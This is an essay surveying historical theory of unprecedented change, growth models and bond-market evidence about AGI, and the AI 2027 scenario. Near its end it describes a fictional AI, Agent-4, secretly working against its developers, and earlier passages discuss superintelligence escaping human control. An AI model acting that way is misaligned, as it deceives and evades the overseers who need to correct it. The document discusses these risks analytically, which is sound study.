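Koselleck argues that the gap opened in the eighteenth century, when people began to expect progress. Immanuel Kant held that the future would be better because it ought to be better, and he tried to show that past experience could not count against this. In France, governments changed often after the Revolution. The poet and politician Alphonse de Lamartine wrote in 1851 that he had lived under eight systems of rule and ten governments since 1790. He had a great deal of political experience but little reason to think it would apply to the next government. Koselleck's formula for the modern attitude is that the less experience people have of something, the more they expect of it. "Communism", for example, named a society that nobody had lived in, so people could easily attach their hopes to it.

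The same period produced the idea that history is a single process. German speakers had used *die Geschichte* as a plural, for many separate histories, and now began to use it as a singular for the whole of history. Simon (2018), in *The story of humanity and the challenge of posthumanity*, argues that this single story needed a main character, and that philosophers gave humanity that role. Condorcet thought that human abilities could go on improving for as long as the Earth lasted. Kant thought that human reason could develop fully only in the species, not in any one person. For Hegel, history was the growing awareness of freedom, first for one person, then for some and finally for all. Marx expected class struggle to end in a classless society. In each of these stories, the main character develops but remains the same character throughout.

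Many people stopped believing this story after the two world wars. Postcolonial and feminist historians later argued that "humanity" had mostly meant Western men. Simon thinks visions of a posthuman future bring back humanity as a single character, but only one that is about to be replaced.

### Better humans, or something better than humans

Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds, and many say they are carrying on the work of the Enlightenment. Simon thinks they misdescribe their own aims. He compares two definitions of transhumanism Nick Bostrom gave in 2003. In the first, it is a movement to improve the human condition, an aim Condorcet would have understood. In the second, it is the study of technologies that will let people "overcome fundamental human limitations". Enlightenment reformers wanted to bring out abilities people already had,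 but Simon reads the second definition as promising a being that is better than human, in the sense of more capable rather than morally superior.

The distinction is less clear than Simon suggests. If a drug let a woman live to 150, she would pass a limit no human has ever passed, but her friends would still think of her as human. A superintelligent machine is a clearer case because nobody has to become one. Simon's argument therefore works better for AI than for the transhumanism he uses to illustrate it.

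Simon (2018) then says in *History Begins in the Future* that such a being would not develop out of the human past. He calls its arrival "unprecedented change", which he defines as the appearance of a new subject that has no origin in the past and no earlier condition to develop from. By "subject" he means the main character of a history, which remains the same entity as it changes. His best example is the technological singularity.

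This is not literally true of AI, since engineers build it, companies pay for it, and today's language models learn from human writing. But Simon is describing a break in the story, not in the causes. If a corner shop grows into a supermarket, a local historian can tell this as the story of one business. If the council knocks the shop down to build a motorway, the shop's story ends, because the motorway is not a later stage of the shop. The historian can still explain why the council wanted the motorway, and an engineer could have forecast its traffic. Forecasts depend on causes, which may continue after the story ends.

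Simon adds that "unprecedented" describes how people perceive a change, and that his argument does not depend on whether the change will happen. As evidence of this perception, he cites the film *Her*, in which a man and an AI operating system develop an intimate relationship. He also cites an experiment with three small robots, two of which the researchers had silenced with pretend "dumbing pills". When the researchers asked which pill each had received, the third robot said that it didn't know, heard its own voice, and corrected itself. His other example is Elon Musk's warning that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. These examples suggest that many people were thinking about AI, but they are weak evidence that people saw it as unprecedented.

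### Whether anyone could describe a posthuman future

Simon then argues in "Why We Can't Know Anything about a Truly Posthuman Future", a short essay in Grunert, Craglia and colleagues' *HumaniTies and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that people cannot know what such a being would do. His main target is Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that the intelligence arising from a planet like ours would fill the matter and energy around it, spread outwards and "create the Universe it wants". Simon replies that Kurzweil can't know this, because we can't define an intelligence as exceeding our capacities and also claim to know its motives. He says many films make the same mistake. But that weakens his earlier evidence, because films that give machines human motives do not show that their audiences imagine something without precedent.

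Simon presents the problem as a dilemma. People who describe a posthuman future use human logic and values, so the future they describe is still a human one. If they take seriously the idea that it would be other than human, they have to admit that they can't fathom it.

The first half of the dilemma confuses a description with the thing described. A zoologist can use human language and mathematics to explain how a bat finds a moth by its echo, but this does not make the bat human. A mind with greater abilities than ours could also still have something in common with us. A simpler objection to Kurzweil is that he assumed a goal for superintelligence without giving good evidence. If Simon were right, nobody could ever find such evidence, even by studying how engineers set the machine's goals.

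Despite his title, Simon sees value in imagining posthuman futures, because he thinks it helps people examine their own values and aims. He also thinks people can understand how such a future might come about, and he insists, against Kurzweil, that a future can be possible without being inevitable or desirable. So a parliament considering whether to license a very large AI project can still ask who is building it, who is paying for it and who could stop it. But its members would also want to know what the finished system was likely to do, and Simon's theory does not help them answer that question.

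### Losing control

Simon (2019), in *History in Times of Unprecedented Change*, argues that a future beyond human reasoning changes people's hopes as well as their fears. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama fears that biotechnology will alter human nature. Bostrom hopes for such a change, because it would let people escape the limits of human nature, and he fears instead the extinction of intelligent life, human or posthuman. In both cases, though, people would be creating something they do not understand, and they might lose control of it or never have control at all. Simon concludes that even the utopias that survive today are dystopian underneath.

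People do not need to understand something fully to control it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a rider can control a horse without knowing what it is like to be a horse. Simon must also assume that the new being could resist control, as a horse might if it were cleverer than its rider. A superintelligence may well be able to do so, but that would be because of its abilities, not because it had no precedent.

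Simon groups AI and other new technologies with nuclear war and climate change as the "postwar triad of cataclysm". People create all three dangers, unlike an asteroid strike. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* introduced its Doomsday Clock in 1947 because of the nuclear threat, with midnight standing for catastrophe. In 2018 it set the clock to two minutes to midnight, considering all three dangers. Simon thinks that climate change and AI in particular have a point of no return, because natural processes may take over the warming that people start, and a machine may surpass the people who build it. He argues that whatever happened after that point would be inaccessible to human reasoning, because humans would no longer be in charge.

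Something can be predictable even if nobody is in charge of it, as the tides are. Scientists can estimate how far the sea would rise if a particular ice sheet melted, although no civilisation has lived through it, because they know the physics and have evidence about ancient climates. Planners who think about nuclear war have less evidence, but they know what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. There is no comparable evidence about superintelligence, because nobody has observed one. A superintelligence might also have its own aims and change its behaviour in response to people's plans, which an ice sheet can't do. These are good reasons to think that AI is harder to forecast than sea level rise or nuclear war.

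AI also differs from the others in that many people are trying to bring it about. Hardly anyone hopes for nuclear war or a ruined climate, although a few people hope for a world without humans. Simon discusses them in his chapter "Utopias of Extinction" (2025). The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which began in 1991, asks people to stop having children so that other species can flourish. Its motto is "May we live long and die out". Simon contrasts these activists, who imagine history continuing after the human world ends, with thinkers such as Fukuyama, who imagined that the world would outlast history. He doubts that the activists have escaped human-centred thinking, because they are humans deciding what is good for the whole planet.

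Simon mentions AGI only in passing in this chapter, but his objection also applies to anyone who would welcome superintelligent machines as humanity's successors. If people can't know what such machines would be like, they can't know that the machines would be worthy successors.

### Whether the story is new

The science fiction writer David Brin, commenting on Vinge's essay in 1998, pointed out that people had announced a transformed world many times before. For most of history, he wrote, people who hoped to rise above the human condition relied on prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline. In the twentieth century some turned to knowledge and skill instead, a tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism". His examples were Marxists, Freudians, eugenicists and the enthusiasts who promised nuclear energy too cheap to meter in the 1950s. Others had put their hopes in space colonies, and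 then in encryption. Brin noticed that such people often felt a kind of contempt for the society around them.

Brin nevertheless thought that a singularity was very likely, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that everyone was doomed unless people became much wiser. This is a reason to want a singularity but hardly evidence that one is coming, and Brin seems to be following the tradition he was describing.

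Scholars of religion have made the comparison in more detail. In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci argued that prominent writers on robotics and AI had adopted a pattern from Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which people who feel alienated from this world look forward to a new one where they will have better bodies. The anthropologist Beth Singler has done fieldwork among transhumanists and people interested in the singularity, and describes how they talk about the end of the world with both hope and despair.

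Simon thinks that such comparisons make new things seem more familiar than they are. When people worry about robots, he complains, historians tell them about medieval automata. Similarly, some scholars argue that humans began to shape the whole planet eleven thousand years ago, but he says that telling this to the delegates at the 2015 United Nations climate conference would hardly have been an adequate response to an immediate call for action. He also borrows a distinction from Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas about extinction, between an apocalypse, which is supposed to reveal the ultimate meaning of things, and extinction, which leaves nobody to find a meaning in it. A Christian who expects Judgement Day expects God to treat the good and the wicked differently, but a machine indifferent to people would kill both.

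Simon is right that an old hope can come true. People told stories about flying for thousands of years before the Wright brothers flew, and those stories were not evidence that flight was impossible. But Brin's list is still useful. Nuclear power stations were built, but they did not make energy too cheap to meter. This is a reason to ask separately whether a technology will work and whether it will transform human life as its enthusiasts promise.

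The comparison with religion is a stronger objection to Simon's claim about perception. If "unprecedented" describes how people see the future, it matters whether earlier people saw it in the same way. The First Letter of John in the New Testament describes a future state that nobody could yet picture: "it doth not yet appear what we shall be". Simon could reply that the believers would still be themselves after they had changed, whereas a machine that replaced humanity would not be us. That is a good reply, but it doesn't cover Kurzweil. He expects people to merge with their machines and still be themselves, so the religious comparison fits him rather well.

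Historians could test part of this disagreement by reading old texts. Simon accepts that Enlightenment thinkers could imagine human extinction from natural causes, but he dates the idea that humanity might destroy itself to the middle of the twentieth century. If his theory is right, predictions that human inventions will replace humanity should be rare before then. Yet at least one writer, Samuel Butler, made such a prediction in 1863, when he argued in a New Zealand newspaper that people were creating their own successors in the form of machines. Simon might reply that Butler had already fitted the new idea into an old story, because he presented it as the next stage of evolution. But that reply would make it difficult for any early text to count against the theory.

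Another test would look at what people do when their predictions fail. Koselleck explains why centuries of failed prophecies did not discredit belief in the end of the world. Believers took each failure as a sign that the next prophecy was more likely to be right, and several generations usually passed between disappointments. Some AI forecasts may have survived in a similar way. For example, I. J. Good's date of 2000 passed, and others named later dates. But Vinge said what would show that he was wrong, and a forecaster who moves her date later after disappointing results and earlier after impressive ones is not behaving like Koselleck's believers. Comparing forecasters' revisions with the evidence available at the time would help show whether they respond to evidence or protect a belief from it, though a protected belief may still be true.

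Neither test would settle whether old categories make historians miss what is new. That is a question of method, and historians can answer it by seeing whether new categories help people notice more. Simon proposes thinking of the past as a series of unprecedented changes too, because people cannot make sense of something unlike everything they know. This concedes a good deal to his opponents, because if there have been earlier breaks, historians can compare them and ask how people coped. Koselleck had already argued that historians can recognise what is new only if they also know which structures last. According to Stanford University Press's *Introduction for Sediments of Time*, a collection of his essays, he hoped to identify recurring conditions from which human conflicts arise. Rivalry between states might be one of them, and it could shape how governments build AI even if nobody can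 say what the AI will do.

Simon's latest book, *Plurihistoricity* (2025), leaves more room for the older idea of history. The publisher, quoted in Progressive Geographies' notice of the book, describes it as a study of conflicting ideas of historical change that exist side by side, in technological utopias, fears of extinction and campaigns to right colonial wrongs. People can hold more than one of these ideas at once. For example, a trade unionist may expect superintelligence within ten years and still begin next year's pay talks from last year's settlement.

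## What growth models and bond markets say about AGI

A trade unionist might expect ordinary pay talks next year and a transformed world within ten years, and a single equation can fit both expectations. Economists use such equations to study explosive growth, and in them "the model breaks down" has an exact meaning. Economists also watch interest rates on long-term government bonds, which depend partly on how rich and safe lenders expect to be decades from now. If investors were sure that AGI would soon change everything, those rates should be unusually high.

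### How output reaches infinity

Call the economy's output Y, and suppose that it grows according to this equation:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

The left side is the speed at which output rises, and a and b are fixed numbers. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is zero, the growth rate never changes and output grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If b is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. This could happen because a larger economy can support more researchers, whose ideas make it larger still. Raising and training a human researcher takes more than twenty years, which slows this loop, but a company can copy an AI system in minutes.

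To see where this leads, collect the Y terms on one side and integrate from the starting level, Y₀:

(Y₀^(−b) − Y^(−b)) / b = at

As Y becomes enormous, Y^(−b) shrinks towards zero, so output becomes infinite when t = 1/(b × aY₀^b). Since aY₀^b is the growth rate at the start,

blow-up time = 1/(b × initial growth rate)

An economy that starts with 3% growth and has b = 0.5 reaches infinity in about 67 years. With b = 1 it takes about 33 years, as output doubles in the first 17 years, again in the next eight and again in the next four, and infinitely many of these shrinking intervals fit into 33 years. The growth rate is still only 4.3% after ten years and 7.5% after twenty, which a pension fund could plan for. It reaches 30% in year 30, then rises to infinity in about three more years.

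No economy can produce an infinite amount from a finite planet, so no one should expect output to become infinite. Something missing from the equation must begin to matter before that date, but we can't work out from the equation what it is or how soon it will matter.

A factor missing from a growth model can make the model fail long before its curve reaches infinity. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the b = 1 curve to two thousand years of world population figures. Their curve, as *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts, reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. It described the past well, but it had no term for family size. Within about a decade of the forecast, and more than fifty years before the predicted date, population growth began to slow as people had smaller families.

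Researchers now apply the same kind of equation to AI software, with software quality in place of Y. The blow-up time follows the same formula, and the researchers who proposed this version also treat the infinity as the point where their model fails. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* points out that the basic equation doesn't show how uncertain the date is or how early an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. In the b = 1 example, growth rises from 3% to about 3.5% in the first five years, which would look like an ordinary boom.

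*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by a researcher at Oxford University, argues that models of this kind make infinity look too easy to reach. The result depends on the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. If each AI system needs three months to produce a successor a thousand times better than itself, four generations in a year give a trillionfold improvement, which is still finite. The curve can become vertical only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, so that successors arrive in days, then seconds. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming vertical, so "exponential" and "singularity" are not the only possibilities.

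### What could slow the loop

Economists' usual objection to explosive growth is that production needs many things at once. If a new drug takes ten years to develop, including four in clinical trials, an AI that does all the other work instantly still leaves a four-year wait. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this constraint into a model of AI as automation. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), growth in their model depends on how easily plentiful inputs can replace scarce ones and on how new ideas come about. Under some assumptions output becomes infinite in finite time, while under others the tasks that machines can't speed up limit growth.

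Robin Hanson, who organized the debate on Vinge's essay, made a similar point that year in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998). He noted that most of what households pay for electricity covers its delivery, so free generation would change the economy little at first. He listed other possible bottlenecks, including land, specialised workers, waste disposal and regulatory approval. To produce explosive growth, he argued, a technology would have to raise the return on the *worst* project still thought worth funding, and do so worldwide. If it made only some projects far more profitable, people would race to be first and use up most of the extra return in the process. He thought that no single invention was likely to pass this test quickly, but that all inventions together might do so in about a century and a half.

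AI research has bottlenecks of its own. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that once AI systems match top human researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of millions of them. But these AI researchers would also need computing power for their experiments and data for training, so progress would not speed up in proportion to their number.

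Whether bottlenecks prevent explosive growth depends on their size. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model two feedback loops. In one, several research sectors help one another, and in the other, higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if the combined effect of the loops is stronger than the effect of new ideas becoming harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent it if task automation advanced fast enough.

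Forecasts of six years and of a century and a half both come from competent economics. The gap between them depends on quantities that people can study, such as how much faster researchers work when they have more computing power. The future is hard to forecast with these models, but better evidence would narrow the range, so they don't support the idea that nothing can be said about it.

### The interest rate as a measure of expectations

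In 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart of GDP per person that splits into several possible futures. In one, ordinary growth continues. In another, output shoots upwards, and in a third, humanity dies out and output falls to zero. Blockworks, a financial news company, wrote that this may be "the greatest chart in the history of economics". The average of these paths is of little use to a planner, since it describes a future that nobody expects. But according to standard theory, investors who took either extreme path seriously would push today's interest rates in the same direction.

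The theory is a formula known as the Ramsey rule, here with an added term for extinction:

r = ρ + δ + γg

The real interest rate, r, is what lenders earn after inflation. Impatience, ρ, is the extra they want because they would rather have things now. The yearly risk of extinction is δ, and lenders who may die before they are repaid have less reason to wait. Growth in consumption per person is g, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra pound half as much. People who expect to be much richer soon would therefore rather borrow than save, which raises the interest rate.

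With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the rule gives these rates:

| Expected growth | Yearly extinction risk | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 3% |
| 20% | none | 21% |
| 2% | 5% | 8% |

Both good and bad AGI should therefore raise real rates. The rate alone would not show which one investors expected, since 7% growth with no risk of extinction also gives a rate of 8%. The size of the effect is uncertain because economists usually estimate γ at about 0.5 to 5. At 20% growth, that range gives rates from 11% to 101%, far above anything in today's bond markets.

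Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed using real interest rates to forecast transformative AI. Their paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, is now titled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They preferred bonds to shares because growth might raise profits but extinction would make shares worthless, and because governments might seize the profits of a company that built transformative AI. Faster growth could even lower share prices, because it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits.

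To check that growth raises rates, they compared professional forecasters' expectations of growth over the next ten years with rates on inflation-linked bonds, which show the real rate fairly directly because their payments rise with prices. They also built a larger sample of up to 89 countries from ordinary bonds and inflation forecasts. When forecasters raised their growth expectations by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. In Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, higher real rates also tended to come before faster growth.

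If that relationship held for growth of 30%, rates would rise by about 15 points. This extrapolates far beyond the data, because Chow and colleagues left out cases in which forecasters changed their growth expectations by more than half a point between surveys, to avoid outliers. Changes in expected growth also explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. The evidence on extinction is more indirect. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, but there is little research on what people do when a danger threatens everyone at once.

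In the original version of the argument, posted online in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They suggested that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

### What rates have done since

Rates are higher now. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate in the United States at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. He thought that level ruled out strong confidence among investors that growth would soon reach 30%, or even 10%. Growth of 5% would be astounding, he said, but hard to detect from interest rates.

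The words "strong confidence" matter because a small chance of transformation would barely raise long-term interest rates. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that money will be of no use to them in 30 years, because everyone is dead or everything is abundant, and that otherwise life will go on as before. A 30-year bond that pays out only at the end is then worth about 10% less to them, which raises its yearly yield by only about 0.35 percentage points. A 50% chance would add 2.3 points and a 90% chance 7.7 points. A rate of 2.75% is therefore good evidence that investors are not nearly certain of a transformation, but they could easily believe there is a one-in-ten chance of it. Ten-year bonds are a better test of short timelines, since a 50% chance of transformation within ten years would add about 7 points.

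We also don't know what the rate would be if investors had never heard of AI. Long-term rates have risen by about three points since the depths of the pandemic, and part of the rise could reflect expectations of AGI. In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) looked for signs of this in the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. By many estimates, it has risen by about one point since 2020. They took four estimates of the natural rate and added up the changes in each during the three-day windows around AI news. If AI news had raised the natural rate, the totals should have been positive, but they showed a fall of between 0.23 and 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise since 2020, and news from central bank meetings explained none. They call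 the rise a puzzle and acknowledge that a short sample and imprecise estimates may be hiding its cause.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025), was the first paper to report that bond yields fell around AI news. It began with models released in 2023 and 2024, and its July 2026 version covers 30 release dates up to December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared the results with those for thousands of sets of random dates. The falls stood out clearly within 15 trading days of a release. The evidence was weaker over 30 days because other news had more time to affect yields.

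They also sorted the releases by how forecasters had reacted on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The typical forecast date for AGI moved closer at 17 releases and further away at 13. Yields fell significantly only around the releases where the date moved closer. So investors seem to respond to how fast AI is progressing, but in the opposite direction to what the Ramsey rule suggests.

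On a simple reading of the rule, each release made investors expect less growth, or less chance of extinction or limitless abundance, but the implied changes are implausibly large. The average release would have cut expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or about 1.5 points over 30 releases. It is hard to believe that investors watched AI improve for three years and concluded that growth would nearly stop. The economics blog Marginal Revolution took the simple reading of the 2025 results and answered the question in the paper's title with "No". Andrews and Farboodi now conclude only that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, and they leave open what investors expect it to do.

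### Who gets the money

The Ramsey rule in its simplest form represents everyone as one average person. If AI makes some people rich and others poor, that average person may have little in common with the people who buy bonds.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect AI to take over all human work. Once it does, each household receives AI labour in proportion to the capital it owns, so a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more of the wages that people used to earn. Households therefore save heavily beforehand, but because they all do so, they give up consumption without any of them gaining a larger share.

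In this model, interest rates on one-year loans rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition, even though more saving would normally push rates down. They rise because capital, unlike a bond, brings a claim on future AI labour, so a household will lend only if the interest makes up for the claim it gives up. The result depends on an allocation rule that Maresca chose for simplicity, on growth of 30% after AI arrives, and on beliefs about timing taken from people who follow AI closely. He acknowledges that the average household probably expects nothing like this.

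A later paper by Maresca has almost the opposite result. In its abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain how this can happen. The gains from AI may go to people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds lose wages. Because the bond buyers expect to be poorer, they save and will lend at very low rates. In little more than a year, Maresca has thus shown that expecting AGI could send interest rates to 16% or to almost nothing, depending on who owns the machines and what people can buy to protect themselves.

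There is some evidence that ownership matters. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that bond yields fell around releases of closed models, which their developers keep to themselves, and rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. That would fit Maresca's later model if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, though other explanations are possible.

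Two other explanations of falling yields do not require anyone to become poorer. Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI enriches wealthy households, who save much of what they gain and so make credit cheaper. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron argue that good news about AI makes government debt safer, because faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. They estimate that an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt. If investors thought this way, the price of insurance against a US default should fall when new AI models are released, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern.

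### Whether low rates are evidence against AGI

The simplest explanation for moderate interest rates is that investors doubt AI will transform the economy soon. They may be right, and unlike most people who talk about AGI, they have money at stake. But their doubt would be about transformative AI, and an investor could expect AGI by 2030 without expecting it to speed up growth much.

Investors may also be wrong. Those who finance AI companies seem more optimistic than those who buy bonds. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (2026) argues that the large technology companies' spending on AI, combined with industry forecasts, implies high expected growth, though with great uncertainty. But a company may build data centres because it fears losing to a rival. Fear may also raise the price of AI shares. In the model in Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026),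 people buy these shares as insurance against an AI that takes their income, and overpay because they can't invest in privately owned AI. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, set up a process in which AI agents wrote all of the paper except its preface.

A more basic objection is that it is hard to profit from correctly predicting the end of money. A trader who is convinced that transformative AI will arrive in 2031 and that the 30-year real rate should be 8% can borrow bonds and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. But she profits only if other investors come to agree with her while money is still useful. If AI kills everyone without warning, she collects nothing, and if it makes everything abundant, she hardly needs her winnings. Meanwhile she has to pay to keep borrowing the bonds, and may run out of money before 2031.

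This objection does not refute the Ramsey rule by itself, because the rule does not depend on clever traders. If millions of ordinary people saved less because they expected to be rich or dead in ten years, interest rates would rise even if no trader bet on AGI. The objection holds only if most savers are not thinking about AGI and the few traders who are can't move the market. Both are plausible. Many people pay into a pension automatically and have never considered what the world will be like when they draw it.

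People who do think about AGI may still have reasons to save. Someone who thinks extinction is likely might keep her money in case people survive and need it. Money might also stay useful amid abundance if AI brings new things to buy. No one in 1900 could buy antibiotics at any price, and a person who expects extra decades of healthy life to go on sale because of AI may want to have savings when they do. Chow and colleagues concede that growth need not raise interest rates if AI brings such new goods, or if people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours'. An objection in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) starts from the similar idea that "economic growth" is not really one thing.

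On present evidence, bond prices count against the view that most investors firmly expect explosive growth or extinction within a decade or two. They are weak evidence about whether investors assign smaller probabilities to these outcomes. They are even weaker evidence about what AI will do, because the link between AGI and interest rates depends on who will own the systems and what will be for sale.

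### What central bankers and economists expect

Central bankers have to set interest rates before the theory is settled. Two at the Federal Reserve both expect AI to make the economy more productive, but they draw opposite conclusions about rates. Michael Barr, a governor, expects AI to increase companies' demand for capital and to make households save less. Christensen and Rudebusch quote him as saying that he had modestly raised his long-term estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the chair, expects AI to lower production costs so much that the Fed can keep rates lower without causing inflation.

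Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Chicago Fed, thinks the right policy depends on whether people see an AI productivity boom coming. Axios reports in *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) that he compares a surprise boom to 1995 and one that everyone already expects to 1999. He thinks an expected boom calls for more caution about inflation, since people may spend the gains before they arrive. Horwich (2026) reports in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that investment in data centres is currently pushing rates up, but a fall in housing investment is offsetting it. These are effects of an ordinary investment boom and would occur even if AGI never came.

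Most economists expect something closer to that boom than to an explosion. In an earlier survey of European economists, cited by Chow and colleagues, 64% chose the answer that AI would raise global growth to between 4% and 6% over the next decade, though many commented that they expected a smaller increase. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes the largest recent survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. Even in the survey's scenario of rapid AI progress, the economists forecast growth far below the 30% that appears in some models, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

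This might reflect good judgement about bottlenecks. It might also come from the survey's design. The researchers prominently displayed past growth figures, which were near 2% for a century, and respondents may have stayed close to them rather than enter something like 30%. Vinge's objection applies here too, since that growth happened in a world where humans did the inventing. The researchers' rapid scenario may also have been milder than the one AI companies have in mind.

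Growth models can also help people judge stories about such a future. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published an essay, written as a memo from June 2028, in which companies replace their office staff with AI, output rises, wages all but vanish, and too few people can afford to buy anything. The essay spread widely, and share prices fell at about the same time, though it is unclear whether the essay was the cause. Halperin thought the story did not add up, because the money companies receive becomes somebody's income, and either that person spends it or someone else borrows and spends it. Spending could still collapse if owners hoarded what workers would have spent. The economist Alex Imas worked through models in which something like this happens, but they needed extreme assumptions. A reader can apply the same check to any story about AGI in which people still buy and sell,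 even without knowing what the machines will invent.

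## AI 2027 and the attempt to forecast in detail

Strategists were writing stories about a future nobody had experienced long before anyone wrote one about AGI. Herman Kahn spent the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mainly for the US Air Force, studying how a nuclear war might start, spread and end. Two nuclear powers had never fought such a war, so he had no record of how often these wars stay limited or how fast survivors rebuild. He still thought some outcomes were far worse than others and that planners ought to know the difference. A table in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* pairs 2 million American dead with economic recovery in one year, and 160 million dead with recovery in 100 years.

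In *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), Herman Kahn answered the many readers who had found his earlier analysis of nuclear war monstrous. He began with forced prostitution in Victorian England, which he thought had lasted so long partly because respectable people would not talk about it. Nuclear war was unthinkable in the same way. People had the concepts they needed to think about it, and physicists could calculate the blast and much of the fallout, but most people preferred not to look. No one could calculate whether a president who had lost one city would destroy one in return or twenty. For questions like this, Kahn wrote scenarios, worked-out stories of one possible future. He argued that in writing a scenario, planners have to face details they could skip in an abstract discussion, and that scenarios can partly replace the case histories they lack.

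An invented case history is a poor substitute for a real one, since it can show only what its writer finds believable. Writing many helps, because someone who has thought through dozens of crises is less likely to assume that any one of them will happen. In 1965 Herman Kahn described a ladder of 44 steps from a diplomatic quarrel to all-out nuclear war, and a crisis could stop or turn back on the way up.

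### The story and the forecasts beneath it

The best-known scenario about AGI, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), appeared in April 2025. It describes month by month how a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds a superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had worked on governance at OpenAI. He left because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). His co-author Eli Lifland had an excellent record in forecasting competitions, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more fun to read.

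AI 2027 calls its own task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go in 2027. It argues that the attempt is still worthwhile, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to play out a war over Taiwan. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy, though Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-writers hoped that what they described would not happen. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, took comments from more than a hundred readers, and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Kokotajlo had some reason for confidence, because in a rougher scenario written in 2021 he had predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

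In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that adding detail makes a forecast less likely to be true but gives people something specific to examine. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening.

When AI 2027 was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but their medians were later, so each thought AGI was more likely to arrive after 2027 than by the end of that year. Similarly, Saturday can be the most likely single day for a baby to be born even if the baby will more probably arrive after Saturday.

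The story begins with AI assistants in 2025 that can order a burrito but often bungle the job. By early 2026 OpenBrain's AI makes the company's research on algorithms 50% faster. China responds that summer by merging its AI companies' research, and in February 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's best model. OpenBrain reaches four milestones in quick succession over the rest of the year.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
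|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The job of the best human programmer in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the intellectual work in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research vastly better than the best human's | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every intellectual task much better than the best human | December 2027 |

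In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. It has learned to value success at its tasks and further AI progress, and regards everything else as an annoying constraint. A whistleblower tells the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and company managers has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with China only two months behind.

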